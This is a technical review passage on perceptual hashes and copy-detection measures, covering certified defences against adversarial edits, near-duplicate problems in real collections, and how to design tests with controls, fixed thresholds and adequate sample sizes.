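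Sun and colleagues tested DualShield with eight hashes on 100 pictures each from ImageNet, MS-COCO and a set of AI-generated pictures. On average, it cut the success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 11.8% and of black-box attacks from 20.6% to 1.3%. Smoothing alone reduced white-box success to 43.8%, so DualShield's other part also contributed.

These attacks were allowed much larger changes than those of Kazempourradi and colleagues. The smallest budget corresponds to a typical change of about 11 levels per colour value, and the largest to about 52, which badly degrades the picture. DualShield stopped nearly all white-box attacks at the smallest budget, but 30.8% succeeded at the largest. At these budgets, white-box attacks always defeated the undefended *DINOHash*, even though its developers had used adversarial training to make it resistant. It may still resist much smaller changes.

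Hardening can only protect pictures that pass through the system before publication, so it can't help a platform recognise harmful pictures already in circulation. The pattern is also sometimes visible, although Sun and colleagues call it imperceptible. On SSIM, a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, pictures hardened for SSCD scored between 0.65 and 0.70. Undefended pictures altered by the smallest attacks scored about 0.62, so the defence altered pictures almost as much as those attacks did.

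### Deriving the certificate

Smoothing also makes a proof possible. Let p be the probability that the registered picture and the query match after random noise is added. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An attacker changes the query by δ, whose length is

‖δ‖ = √(Σ dᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the change in colour value i. The attack succeeds if it lowers the probability of a match to one half or less.

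How quickly p can fall depends on which noisy pairs match. In the worst case for the defender, all the matching pairs lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other arrangement with the same p loses matches faster. Measured along δ, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve, so the boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the unaltered pair. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Moving the query towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ reduces the probability of a match to

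Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Nobody knows p exactly, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from 5,000 noisy comparisons and use a lower confidence bound, p_low. The certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_low)

With σ = 0.10, 99.9% confidence and 5,000 comparisons per pair, the largest possible radius is 0.2993. This requires all 5,000 comparisons to match, in which case p_low is 0.001^(1/5000), or 0.9986, and R is 0.10 × 2.993 = 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes have exactly this average radius, so it cannot show which of the seven is most robust. At the same noise level and confidence, a radius of 0.4 would take about 218,000 comparisons per pair, all of them matches.

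The guarantee has up to a one in a thousand chance of error for each certified pair. It applies to comparing two pictures, not to searching a registry. If an operator used the unprotected hash to shortlist candidates from a large registry, an attack could keep the original off the shortlist, and the original would never go through the protected comparison.

### What a radius of 0.3 allows

Sun and colleagues resize every picture to 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, on a scale from 0 to 1. That makes 786,432 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a length of 0.3 allows a change of

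0.3 / √786,432 ≈ 0.00034

per value, or 0.086 of one level on the usual 255-level scale. Alternatively, the attacker could change about 5,850 values, 0.7% of the total, by one level each. Turning a single black pixel white has a length of √3, or 1.73, almost six times the radius.

Brightening the whole picture by one level, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, is a change of length 3.5, nearly 12 times the certified radius. Recompression with a typical error of one level has the same length. The two-level attacks by Kazempourradi and colleagues had a typical error of about 1.1 levels, or a length of 3.8 at this picture size. The certificate therefore doesn't cover even those invisible changes, although DualShield withstood most of the much larger attacks in its own tests.

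Geometric edits fall even further outside the certified radius, because they move content from one pixel to another. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by five levels, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel produces a change of length about 17. Sun and colleagues state that their certificate covers only changes added to the pixel values, within the radius, not crops, rotations or colour edits in general.

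### More misses on crops and rotations

The defence also made most of the hashes worse at recognising images after ordinary geometric edits. The table compares each hash before and after adding DualShield. It uses the mildest settings tested, with crops that kept 90% of each side and rotations of 2 degrees. The white-box success figures are averages over the three attack budgets.

| Hash (all figures in %) | White-box attack success | Crops missed | Rotations missed | Unrelated pairs matched, with DualShield |
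|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100 → 20.6 | 0 → 26.7 | 0 → 14.2 | 0 |
| DINOHash | 100 → 14.0 | 1.3 → 6.4 | 2.0 → 11.9 | 0 |
| HybridHash | 100 → 1.0 | 0 → 2.0 | 0 → 1.4 | 0.3 |
| SSCD | 100 → 3.3 | 2.0 → 79.3 | 1.3 → 69.0 | 0 |
| SimDINO | 100 → 43.7 | 0.7 → 22.9 | 0 → 18.8 | 0 |
| ViT2Hash | 100 → 12.0 | 0.7 → 12.2 | 0 → 3.5 | 0 |
| C-PDNA | 94.2 → 0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 4.7 → 0.7 | 5.7 |
| C-PDQ | 94.7 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 100 |

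The protected version of SSCD was very hard to attack but missed most of the slightly cropped or rotated copies. Anyone could evade it by trimming the edges of a picture, without knowing anything about the model. Sun and colleagues summarise its miss rate as 23.6%, averaged over seven kinds of edit. This average understates the miss rate on crops and rotations because the model missed no copies under four of the seven edits.

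Hardening probably caused much of this loss. With smoothing alone, SSCD missed 35% of the crops and 31.7% of the rotations. Adding the hardening pattern roughly doubled both figures and raised misses on blurred copies from 0.8% to 17.2%, but it eliminated every miss on brightened copies. This is possibly because SSCD had come to rely on a fine pattern in fixed positions, which brightening preserves and cropping or blurring disrupts.

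The exact percentages are uncertain. Sun and colleagues used 150 pictures for these tests, but SSCD's results fit 23, 20 and 5 misses out of 29, or the same fractions of a larger total. Perhaps the researchers counted only pairs that matched before the edit. Even with 29 pairs, the 95% interval for the crop miss rate would be about 60 to 92%, so chance does not explain the increase from 2%.

C-PDQ's perfect scores are meaningless because it also matched every unrelated pair. Excluding C-PDQ raises the average white-box attack success rate with DualShield from 11.8% to 13.5%. The zeros in the last column come from only 2,000 pairs per hash, too few to rule out a false-match rate of one in a thousand.

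### Certificates from a specially trained hash

*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a hash designed for certification from the start, with versions called C-PDNA and C-PDQ. The hash is trained so that verification software can calculate limits on how much a small change in the picture can alter the digest. This certificate is deterministic, so it has no sampling error and needs no noisy comparisons, but an operator has to replace the existing hash to use it.

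In Sun and colleagues' tests, CertPHash's certificates had an average radius of 0.297 for C-PDNA and 0.128 for C-PDQ, in the same units as DualShield's. They too cover only tiny changes to pixel values. Yang and colleagues report strong performance in detecting illicit content, which is hard to reconcile with a hash that matches everything. The likely explanation is that Sun and colleagues allowed 20% of the bits to differ for all eight hashes, a threshold that may be far too lenient for C-PDQ. Whatever the reason, a certificate against missed copies does not protect against false matches.

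### Certificates for rotation and scaling

Certificates for geometric edits exist, but for image classifiers. They need a different method because rotating a picture or changing its contrast alters the pixel values too much for ordinary smoothing (*TSS*, 2020). *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) therefore varies the angle of rotation instead of adding noise to the pixels. In an ideal case, the same formula then gives a radius in degrees. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the classifier gives the same answer with a probability of at least 0.9, the radius is 10 × 1.28, or about 13 degrees.

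Rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't produce exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 15, because the software estimates new pixel values each time. The calculation above assumes the pixels are identical, so Fischer and colleagues bound the resulting error. Depending on how they bound it, the result ranges from a heuristic defence to a guarantee for each picture.

*GSmooth* (2022) notes that smoothing methods had been limited to simple transformations, such as rotation and translation, and tries to extend them to more complex ones. Smoothing certificates always carry a small chance of error. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) seeks deterministic certificates for edits such as rotation and scaling that are fast enough to use during training, since earlier deterministic methods were too slow.

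A search found no certificate of this kind for a similarity measure. One for rotation seems feasible, since DualShield already treats the decision about a pair as a binary classification. One for cropping would be harder, because software can rotate a picture in either direction but can't restore content that has been cropped out. Sun and colleagues leave certificates for structured edits to future work.

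## What real collections and deployment reveal

Testers who make edited copies know which original each one came from. A shop's catalogue, a music archive or a set of medical scans has no such record, so when a measure matches two files, the match may be an error or a copy that no one had noticed. Often only a person comparing the two can tell. Copies the measure misses are harder to find, because nobody compares two files unless something suggests they are related.

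### Duplicate tracks in a music archive

The Free Music Archive lists some recordings under two track numbers. Kazempourradi and colleagues set aside 400 of its recordings as unregistered to measure false matches, but 17 were second copies of tracks in the registry. Chromaprint, audfprint and NMFP matched these copies perfectly, and every such match would count as false unless the testers corrected the labels.

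With the labels corrected, Chromaprint's detection rate was 70.4% at a query-level false-match rate of 1%. Without the correction it was 36.4%, and every other method lost at least half of its detections.

A few duplicates can do this much damage because of the way testers set the threshold. Suppose that a share c of the supposedly unregistered queries are really copies of registered files, and that the tester allows a false-match rate of a. Edited versions of these hidden copies score about as high as edited versions of the registered files. The threshold can let through at most a/c of the hidden copies, so it lets through only about the same share of the real ones:

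detection rate ≲ a/c

Here a is 1% and c is 17/400, or 4.25%, which gives a limit of about 24%. Chromaprint did somewhat better, but the threshold came from only half of the unregistered recordings. If that half happened to contain five or six of the 17 duplicates, the limit would be 40% or 33%, respectively.

### Variants of one design in a catalogue

Near-copies were far more common among the Amazon product photographs. Sellers put the same artwork on phone cases for different models, or offer the same ring with a different stone. Before scoring, Kazempourradi and colleagues treated two photographs as duplicates if they were close enough on any one of three measures: PDQ (at most 16 of 256 bits different), SSCD (a similarity of at least 0.80) or DINOv2-B (at least 0.95). This rule removed 6,015 of the registry's 100,000 photographs of other products and almost a quarter (486) of the 2,000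 unregistered photographs.

They then repeated the evaluation twice, first removing only the pairs on which two of the three measures agreed, then removing no pairs. The table gives detection rates at a query-level false-match rate of 1%.

| Descriptor (detection rate in %) | Any one measure | Two of three | No removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 76.2 | 70.4 | 21.3 |
| SSCD | 72.5 | 60.1 | 23.6 |
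| DINOv2-B | 65.3 | 54.2 | 20.1 |
| DINOv2-S | 62.5 | 54.6 | 19.4 |
| PDQ | 49.5 | 47.6 | 21.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 40.1 | 36.5 | 18.5 |

Without any removal, nine of the ten methods in this comparison detected between 17 and 24% of the copies. The tenth, a 256-bit version of pHash, had no usable threshold and detected none. A method would score about 20% if it found every copy under seven of the benchmark's 36 conditions and none under the rest. The formula for hidden copies predicts only about 4%. The variants probably did less damage than the formula predicts because most differ visibly from the registered picture and so score lower than a lightly edited copy.

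The variants also removed almost all of the difference between methods. SSCD's lead over PDQ shrank from 23 points to 2, because a descriptor that is good at finding edited copies also finds the same design in other colours.

The removal rule also has a weakness, because it relies on three of the methods being tested. It removes SSCD's highest-scoring false matches, which allows a lower threshold for SSCD. When two measures had to agree, SSCD lost 12 points and DINOv2-B lost 11, while the ISC21 winner, which had no part in the rule, lost six. PDQ lost only two despite its part in the rule, so having a part in it cannot fully explain the losses. At the stricter pair-level rate of one in ten million, SSCD fell from 71.2% to 51.2%, below DINOv2-S at 54.4%. SSCD's ten-point lead over DINOv2-S in the main results therefore depends on which near-copies the testers removed.

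Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that an operator gains more by grouping all variants of a design than by choosing a better descriptor. The table supports them on the size of the effect, but they removed the variants from the test instead of grouping them, and a shop has to keep the products it sells in its catalogue. If it groups them, a search returns a family of products, and someone still has to pick the right one. An unregistered variant, such as a competitor's imitation, would also still match the group. The detection rates in the first column therefore apply to a catalogue with few near-copies, and a real shop may not reach them.

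### The same artwork or the same file

Whether some near-copies should count as matches depends on what the operator is looking for. The benchmark included 54 recoloured or re-mounted versions of registered photographs. In 216 searches with these versions, apparently four for each, SSCD matched the registered photograph 139 times, DINOv2-S 96 times, PDQ 31 times and pHash three times.

An illustrator looking for unauthorised uses of a design wants all 216 searches to match. SSCD is the best of the four methods for her, although it misses about a third. A provenance service has to return the record of one particular photograph, so returning the record for a ring with a blue stone is an error if the picture shows the ring with a red one. None of the searches should match for the service, so pHash is almost perfect and SSCD is wrong 64% of the time. No threshold suits both users, because every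 match the illustrator wants is an error for the service.

PDQ and pHash miss these pictures for the same reasons that they miss other edits, such as a shift of the content within the frame or a change in which areas are lighter, and not because they detect a different product. The counts also favour SSCD somewhat, because a picture entered this group only if PDQ, SSCD or DINOv2-B had already scored it as a near-copy. Other photographs of the same product, taken separately, were rarely matched. SSCD had the highest rate, at 0.7%.

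### Medical scans in several datasets

Researchers who train medical models often merge older public datasets into larger ones, so the same scan can end up in both the training and test data, which inflates the test results. For example, the LiTS liver scans are in both CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, and the later AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of those datasets. Curators may also crop the scans, resample them or clip their brightness when they merge datasets.

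Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched for such copies among 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. Their hash shrinks each scan to a grid of 16 by 16 by 16 cells and writes one bit per cell to record whether its brightness is above or below the grid's median. Two scans count as duplicates if at most 100 of the 4,096 bits (2.4%) differ.

The hash found 56,051 duplicate pairs, of which 44,727 had identical codes. Kirchhoff and colleagues found another 62,436 pairs only by adapting the method to particular datasets, for instance by clipping the brightness before hashing, or by tracing the history of a dataset by hand. The standard hash therefore found fewer than half of the known duplicates.

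Clipping replaces every brightness value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit of that range. It should do little harm to this hash in most scans, because it seldom changes which cells are brighter than the median. But when air fills more than half of a scan, the median is the brightness of air, and the bits for the air cells are almost entirely noise. If a curator clips such a scan to the range of soft tissue, all the air takes on one value and those bits change. Such scans may be why some datasets needed special treatment.

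Kirchhoff and colleagues list crops, padding, rotations and flips among the changes the hash does not tolerate. The effect of a crop depends on its direction. In a slice 512 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide, each cell covers 32 voxels, so trimming two from each side moves the outermost content by a sixteenth of a cell. If the scan has only 40 slices, each cell covers two and a half slices, so trimming two from each end moves the outermost content by most of a cell. A tester who measures crops only in voxels would rate these two as equally severe.

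Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs, each consisting of a scan and the closest candidate the search had found for it. Duplicates made up 989 of the 1,000 pairs within the distance threshold and 974 of the 4,000 pairs beyond it. The sample was stratified by distance, so the second figure is not the miss rate for the whole collection. That figure also leaves out any copy so heavily altered that some other scan was closer.

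Many of the 974 missed pairs were different reconstructions of one scan, or images taken at different phases after injection of a contrast agent. Someone who wants to keep a patient's images from appearing in both training and test data needs these pairs to match, but for deleting redundant files alone, it may be preferable to keep both images.

Removing the known duplicates would shrink the collection by 40,635 scans, or 7.2%. Kirchhoff and colleagues call their count of duplicate pairs a lower bound. They propose that curators record where each dataset came from, since comparing images cannot fully reconstruct that history.

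### Cleaning a collection of web images

Aubin and colleagues also had to remove repeated images when they built MONET, a collection of 103.8 million images for training image generators, narrowed down from 2.9 billion. Repeated images waste training time and make a generator more likely to memorise them. Because pHash was unreliable for crops, flips and colour shifts, they used it only as a first step and then searched the remaining images for duplicates with SSCD.

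Checks for repeated web addresses and pHash matches removed about 19.7 million images within individual sources and another 1.94 million across sources. The learned descriptor SSCD then removed 5.22 million of the remaining 117 million, or 4.5%. The simpler steps accounted for four-fifths of the removals but missed millions of near-copies. All the deduplication took only 2 to 3% of the project's 175,000 GPU hours, so SSCD added little computing time.

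The number of removals also gives a rough upper limit on how often SSCD matched unrelated images at the 0.75 threshold. The lowest false-match rate that the image benchmark could measure was one in a hundred million pairs. At that rate, an average image would match more than one unrelated image among the 117 million, and SSCD would have removed a large part of the collection. It removed 4.5%, including the true duplicates, so the rate must have been below about one in a billion if false matches were spread evenly. It could have been higher if they clustered on a few kinds of picture, such as plain logos. The estimate is specific to MONET, whose images had already been filtered for size and visual appeal, and would not hold for a catalogue full of near-identical products.

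Nobody can calculate a detection rate for MONET, because no list of its true duplicates exists. Aubin and colleagues inspected pairs on both sides of the 0.75 threshold and found that those below it showed related but distinct pictures, such as different frames from one series. This supports the threshold for pairs that score close to it, but it is weak evidence about screenshots and overlays, which can score far lower and which SSCD often missed in the benchmark. The search also compared each image only with its 64 nearest neighbours, although this was enough to cover the largest group of duplicates observed.

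### Watermarks as unplanned edits

A provenance service may itself alter the files it later has to recognise. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, an invisible watermark called TrustMark broke 62% of the ISCC code's matches but only 0.3% of PDQ's. TrustMark typically changes colour values by about two levels out of 255, judging by its average error on another set of pictures.

The attack experiments suggest that almost any faint pattern can have this effect on the ISCC code. Changes of at most two levels broke 54% of its matches, although they were designed to defeat three neural networks, not the ISCC code. In both cases the likely cause is the trimming of plain borders.

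Services add watermarks because a watermark can identify a picture when the descriptor fails. After the benchmark's edits, the software could read TrustMark's key from 62% of the copies, DINOv2-S identified 61%, and at least one of the two succeeded for 69%. Combining them helps only modestly because both fail on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots and overlays. A working service would probably gain less, since it also has to decide what to do when the two point to different records.

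### Different codes on different processors

A service may compute a picture's digest on a server when someone registers it and on a laptop when someone else looks it up. To test whether the machine affects the result, Kazempourradi and colleagues processed the same 200 images on a server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia graphics card, and on an Apple laptop. PDQ, pHash, dHash and the ISCC code gave identical results on both machines. The learned descriptors differed only by rounding, with a similarity of at least 0.9998 between the two versions.

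Two older hashes gave different codes for the same file. The Marr–Hildreth hash, based on edges in the picture, differed for 89% of the files, by up to 64 of its 576 bits. In 23 of the 200 cases, the difference was large enough that the file no longer matched itself. wHash differed for 14% of the files, by up to 31 of its 64 bits, about as far apart as two unrelated pictures.

Both hashes filter the picture with calculations that the two processors round differently. Each bit depends on whether a value is above or below a cutoff, so even a tiny rounding error can flip the bit when the value is very close to the cutoff. Plain white backgrounds probably make these flips more common, because they give many areas almost the same value. A learned descriptor made of decimal numbers has no such cutoffs, so rounding errors hardly change its score.

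Video adds another source of differences. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the two types of machine decoded video files to identical frames but produced slightly different colours when converting those frames to the red, green and blue values that a neural network takes as input. They discovered this using a watermark detector, whose output changed by up to two of 256 bits. When both machines received the same converted frames, the detector's results agreed almost exactly. Learned video descriptors also start from converted frames, so an operator who wants the same digest everywhere has to use the same conversion software as well as the same model.

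## How to design a test that reveals failures

Many failures of similarity measures appear only when someone tries a new kind of edit, a stricter threshold or another collection. A tester can find most of them earlier by making certain decisions before seeing any results and adding a few comparisons that the akash experiment lacked.

### Which pairs should match

The tester starts by writing down which versions count as the same item. For a photo library, the rule might be that cropped, filtered and recompressed copies should match, but a second photograph of the same scene should not. Without a written rule, the tester may be tempted to excuse a false match afterwards as a "related picture", which makes the measured false-match rate too low.

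The rule for deciding which files count as similar should not favour any of the measures under test. For example, a rule described by Harichandran and colleagues, that two files are similar if they share a long enough stretch of bytes, would favour tools that look for shared bytes. If the tester makes the edited copies, they know from the start which original each copy came from. People have to judge any other close pairs, preferably without knowing which measure returned them.

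The test also needs hard negatives, such as two photographs of the same product, a registered song and a live recording of it, or two programs built with the same libraries. A random sample contains few such pairs, so a descriptor that recognises mugs in general could seem to recognise individual photographs of mugs. The tester should report results on hard negatives separately, because any combined rate would depend on their share of the test set, which is arbitrary.

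Finally, the tester divides the sources into three groups, for training, for setting thresholds and for the final test. Related sources, such as clips from one film, variants of one design or versions of one malware family, stay in the same group. Otherwise, the detection rate might be high only because the model memorised the source during training.

### A ladder of severities for each family

A measure that tolerates a 5% crop may fail at 20%, so a test needs several severities of each type of change. For crops, it might keep 95, 90, 80, 70, 50 and 30% of each side. Harichandran and colleagues describe FRASH, an early example for byte-level tools. It inserts larger and larger blocks at the start of a file, cuts the file down to find the smallest fragment that still matches, and makes random changes throughout. It also finds the smallest block that two otherwise different files must share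 to match.

Severities in different families of distortion are hard to compare. For example, JPEG quality 50 is not equivalent to a crop to 50%. Human judgements could provide a common scale. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares image classifiers with people on twelve families of distortion at graded strengths, using about 83,000 human trials. A tester of copy detectors could likewise ask people whether they still recognise the original, and stop increasing the severity of each distortion when most of them say no.

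Edited programs also have to run to be good test cases, because a malware author would have no use for a broken one. The tester can run the original and the edited copy in an isolated virtual machine with the same inputs, then compare their output, the files they write and the network connections they open. Many programs read the clock or draw random numbers, so the tester has to run the original twice to see how much its behaviour varies without any edit. Malware is harder to check because it may stay inactive when it detects the analysis.

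The tester removes broken copies before scoring and reports how many were removed for each family. If a packer breaks 40% of the programs, the detection rate applies only to the other 60%.

### Withholding families and combinations

To test how a measure handles unfamiliar edits, the tester has to keep whole families of edits, such as all crops, out of training. If the training crops keep 70 to 90% of each side and the test crops keep 50%, the test measures tolerance of stronger crops, which is easier to achieve than tolerance of a new kind of edit.

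An edit's name doesn't reliably show whether the edit is new to the network. *AnyPattern*, by Wang and colleagues, lists both "Erasing", which removes a random area, and "DropArea", which also blanks out parts of the image. It also lists "AutoAug", an existing recipe that mixes many geometric and colour changes. A tester who withheld every edit with a colour in its name but kept AutoAug would still be training on colour changes. The network may also have seen a withheld edit during pretraining, so the tester should record what is known about that too.

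Combinations of edits need their own test, since people often crop a picture, add a caption and then upload it to a site that recompresses it. Suppose two pictures count as a match when their similarity is at least 0.75, and a crop and a caption each lower the score from 1 to 0.85. The edited picture still matches the original after either edit alone, but if their effects add up, the two together lower the score to 0.70 and the match is lost. Tests of single edits would miss this failure.

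Eight families of edits form 28 pairs, or 56 if the order matters, as it often does. For example, cropping after adding a caption can remove part of the caption. The tester can train the model on some pairs and withhold the rest. If the model does well on each edit alone but poorly on the withheld pairs, that would mean it also needs examples of combinations.

### Setting the threshold before the test

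The tester uses the calibration sources to set one threshold for each measure, chosen so that all measures have the same false-match rate. The tester then applies that threshold to every family of edits without changing it. A separate threshold for each family would make the results look better than they are, because in practice nobody knows which edit a file has been through.

The unregistered calibration files need the same edits as the registered ones, because some edits make unrelated files more alike. A threshold set using only unedited files may be too lenient for the edited files that arrive later.

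Saving the score of every query is also worthwhile. Kazempourradi and colleagues repeated their retrieval tests two days later because they had not kept the individual scores needed for confidence intervals. They also found that the background music in one audio edit had changed between runs, so they now identify each background track by name and checksum.

### Controls

A detection rate alone does not show why a measure succeeded or failed. Four controls help rule out the most likely misreadings.

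| Control | Expected result | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network with the same features | Lower detection than the trained model | That training produced a tolerance which the features already provided |
| Hand-designed hash that learns from no data | Depends on the edit | That a model fails because an edit is unfamiliar, when the edit is hard for every method |
| Lossless re-save | Same digest, if the measure decodes files first | That a crop caused a failure which saving the file caused |
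| Unrelated files with the same edit | No match | That the measure recognises the item, when it recognises the edit |

For the untrained control, the tester can use both the network with its initial random weights and a plain distance between the features. If either does nearly as well as the trained model, training has added little.

A lossless re-save, such as converting a bitmap to PNG or a WAV file to FLAC, is a useful control because it changes the bytes but not the content. For a spreadsheet, the tester can unzip the file and zip it again at another compression level. A measure that works on pixels should return the same digest for the PNG as for the bitmap. If it doesn't, the likely cause is a fault in the test software, such as a lost colour profile. A byte-level measure will probably fail this control, and if it does, its later failures on cropped PNGs can't be attributed to cropping.

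The control with unrelated files can change whether a measure appears reliable. McKeown and Buchanan added the same 30-pixel black border to 250,000 photographs and compared each with 50 others. For Blockhash, which records the brightness of each block of a picture, the border reduced the average distance between unrelated photographs from 49% of the bits to 33%. A photograph and its bordered copy differed by 28% on average. A threshold of 28% would therefore catch roughly half of the bordered copies, but if the distances follow a bell curve, it would also match nearly a fifth of the unrelated bordered pairs.

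NeuralHash, Apple's learned hash, did not have this problem. The average distance between unrelated photographs stayed at 50% with the border, and a photograph differed from its own bordered copy by only 8%. A test that compared only originals with their copies would have missed much of this difference between the two hashes.

For executables, the same control means packing unrelated programs with the same tool and checking that they don't match one another. Without this check, a measure could reach a high detection rate on packed files by giving them all similar digests.

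### Sources and sample size

A similarity measure tends to succeed or fail on the edited copies of one source together. A photograph of a plain blue sky is hard to identify in any version, while one of a crowded market is easy to identify in most. Treating every copy as independent therefore makes the results look more certain than they are.

Suppose a test has 100 sources with ten copies each, and the measure detects 90% of the copies. If the 1,000 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2 percentage points either way. If all ten copies of a source were always detected or missed together, the test would contain only 100 independent results, and the interval would extend about 6 points either way.

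Kazempourradi and colleagues deal with this by resampling sources. The software draws 2,000 photographs with replacement from the 2,000 registered ones, so some appear several times and others not at all. All the edited copies of each drawn photograph are included. The software redraws the calibration sources in the same way, sets a new threshold and recalculates the detection rate. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the detection rates form the interval, which therefore includes the uncertainty in the threshold.

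To compare two measures on the same sources, the tester calculates how many more copies one measure detected than the other for each source. If the measures were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The tester therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one. Dozens of comparisons will produce some apparent differences by chance, so the tester should choose the important comparisons in advance and correct for their number.

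A test that finds no false matches also needs a surprisingly large number of sources. Let p be the true share of unregistered sources that produce a false match in at least one version. The chance of finding none among n independent sources is (1 − p)ⁿ. An exact two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is the value of p at which this chance is 0.025:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

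For the upper end to be below one in a thousand, n has to exceed

ln 0.025 / ln 0.999 = 3,687.03

The tester needs 3,688 sources, or about 5,570 if there is a single false match. The limit applies only to a registry of the size tested.

In a related test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, several audio watermark detectors raised no false alarms in 414 trials. The trials used nine versions of each of 46 recordings, so they were not independent. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is therefore 7.7%, rather than the 0.9% it would have been with independent trials.

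### The video threshold that let through too much

The same benchmark shows what can happen when a threshold is based on too few sources. For each file type, the threshold was meant to let 1% of unregistered queries match something in the registry. The table compares this target with the rate on new sources.

| File type | Sources that set the threshold | Queries made from them | Rate on new sources, by method (%) |
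|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 769 | 27,684 | 0.2–1.3 |
| Audio | 193 | 4,053 | 0.8–1.9 |
| Video | 20 | 500 | 3.2–6.8 |

For video, Kazempourradi and colleagues set each threshold just above the sixth-highest of the 500 scores, so that five queries passed. Each clip supplied 25 queries (the original and 24 edited versions), so all five could come from one clip.

Suppose 5% of all clips closely resemble something in the registry, and every version of those clips scores high. The chance that a random set of 20 clips contains none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the set contains none, the threshold would be based only on easier clips, and about 5% of new queries would match.

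The rates of 3.2 to 6.8% are uncertain because they also come from only 20 clips. Kazempourradi and colleagues report 95% intervals that reach as high as 17%. The rates correspond to 16 to 34 queries, which one or two clips could have produced. All eight methods exceeded the target, but they used the same clips, so these are not eight independent failures. Clips from the same film also resemble one another, so 20 clips may contain less information than 20 unrelated videos.

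The benchmark requires at least five false matches in the calibration data, but this did not prevent the problem because the five video queries were enough to meet the requirement. A stricter rule would require false matches from five different sources, which means about 500 clips for a 1% target. With only 20 clips, the tester can still publish Recall@1 but should not promise a particular false-match rate.

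### Reporting every family

An average over many files can hide a serious failure. When McKeown and Buchanan enlarged photographs by half, 98% of the wHash codes stayed the same, and the average distance was below 0.1% of the bits. But for at least one photograph, 54 of the 64 bits changed. The tester should therefore report results for every family and severity, name the worst family, and examine the files that failed.

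The report should also give separate results for different kinds of content. In the watermark tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, a weak setting of the PixelSeal watermark preserved 96.5% of the hidden bits after JPEG compression, above the required 95%. On the collection with the smallest pictures, it preserved only 93.6% and failed.

The worst result in a long list is partly bad luck. Suppose a measure detects exactly 90% of the copies in each of 20 families, and the tester uses 50 separate sources for each family. The lowest of the 20 results will average about 82%. Testing the worst family again on new sources shows how much of the shortfall is real.

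These results still depend on the edits the tester chose. A tester who expects deliberate evasion should also search for the worst edit within each family.

### The 2018 experiment as a grid

Azarafrooz and Brock trained akash on one family of edits, for one file type and with one set of features. A fuller version would train many copies of the same network on different families and test each of them on every family. Geirhos and colleagues used this design for classifiers, and a version for similarity measures could cover the following families:

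| File type | Edit families | Features to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Recompression, crops, recolouring, rotations and flips, overlays | Byte counts; pixels |
| Audio | Recompression, excerpts, noise, pitch, tempo | Byte counts; spectrogram |
| Executables | Bit substitution, insertion and deletion, recompilation, packing | Byte counts; byte counts after unpacking |

For each file type and set of features, the tester trains one network on all families together. For each family, the tester also trains one network on that family alone and one on all the others. All networks get the same number of training pairs and passes through the data, so differences in their results cannot be due to longer training. The tester trains each network three times with different random starting weights to measure how much the results vary by chance.

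The next table shows how such a grid might look for executables with akash's byte counts. All the numbers are invented. The test set has 10,000 edited programs, most with mild edits because these are easy to produce. All rows use the same false-match rate. The table omits three of the four rows that leave out one family.

| Training (invented detection rates in %) | Bit substitution (6,000 files) | Insertion and deletion (3,000) | Recompilation (300) | Packing (700) | Average over all files |
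|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 95 | 20 | 0 | 87.3 |
| Bit substitution | 99 | 97 | 50 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Insertion and deletion | 98 | 99 | 52 | 0 | 90.1 |
| Recompilation | 97 | 96 | 80 | 0 | 89.4 |
| Packing | 90 | 88 | 30 | 2 | 81.4 |
| All except packing | 99 | 98 | 78 | 0 | 91.1 |
| All four | 98 | 97 | 76 | 2 | 90.3 |

The network trained on bit substitutions averages 90% but detects no packed programs. Weighting each family equally would lower its average to 61.5%, which is less misleading but still doesn't show that the network misses every packed program.

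Ranking networks by their average score can also put them in the wrong order. Training on recompilation instead of bit substitutions raises detection of recompiled programs from 50 to 80%, but the average falls slightly because the test set contains few such programs. The untrained network would score 87.3%, so in this example the features account for most of the apparent success.

### Missing training edits or missing information

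The grid also helps explain the failures. In the recompilation column, detection rises from 50 to 80% when training includes recompiled programs, which means the network mainly lacked suitable examples. In the packing column, detection stays at or below 2% even when training includes packed programs, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to help.

To check whether the features cause the failure, the tester repeats the experiment with byte counts taken after unpacking. If a network trained on the other three families then detects, say, 93% of the packed programs, the original features lacked the necessary information. The control with unrelated packed programs can confirm this. If a looser threshold raised detection of packed programs to 50% but also matched 48% of the unrelated packed pairs, the original byte counts would barely distinguish a program's packed copy from any other packed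 program.

The same comparison works for images and audio. These numbers are invented too.

| Test edit | Features | Untrained (%) | Trained on the other families (%) | Trained on all families (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song two semitones higher | Spectrogram | 3 | 8 | 91 |
| Photograph cropped to half of each side | 64 coarse wave patterns, as in pHash | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Photograph cropped to half of each side | All pixels | 6 | 63 | 92 |
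| Photograph at half size on top of another | All pixels, one vector per picture | 0 | 6 | 38 |

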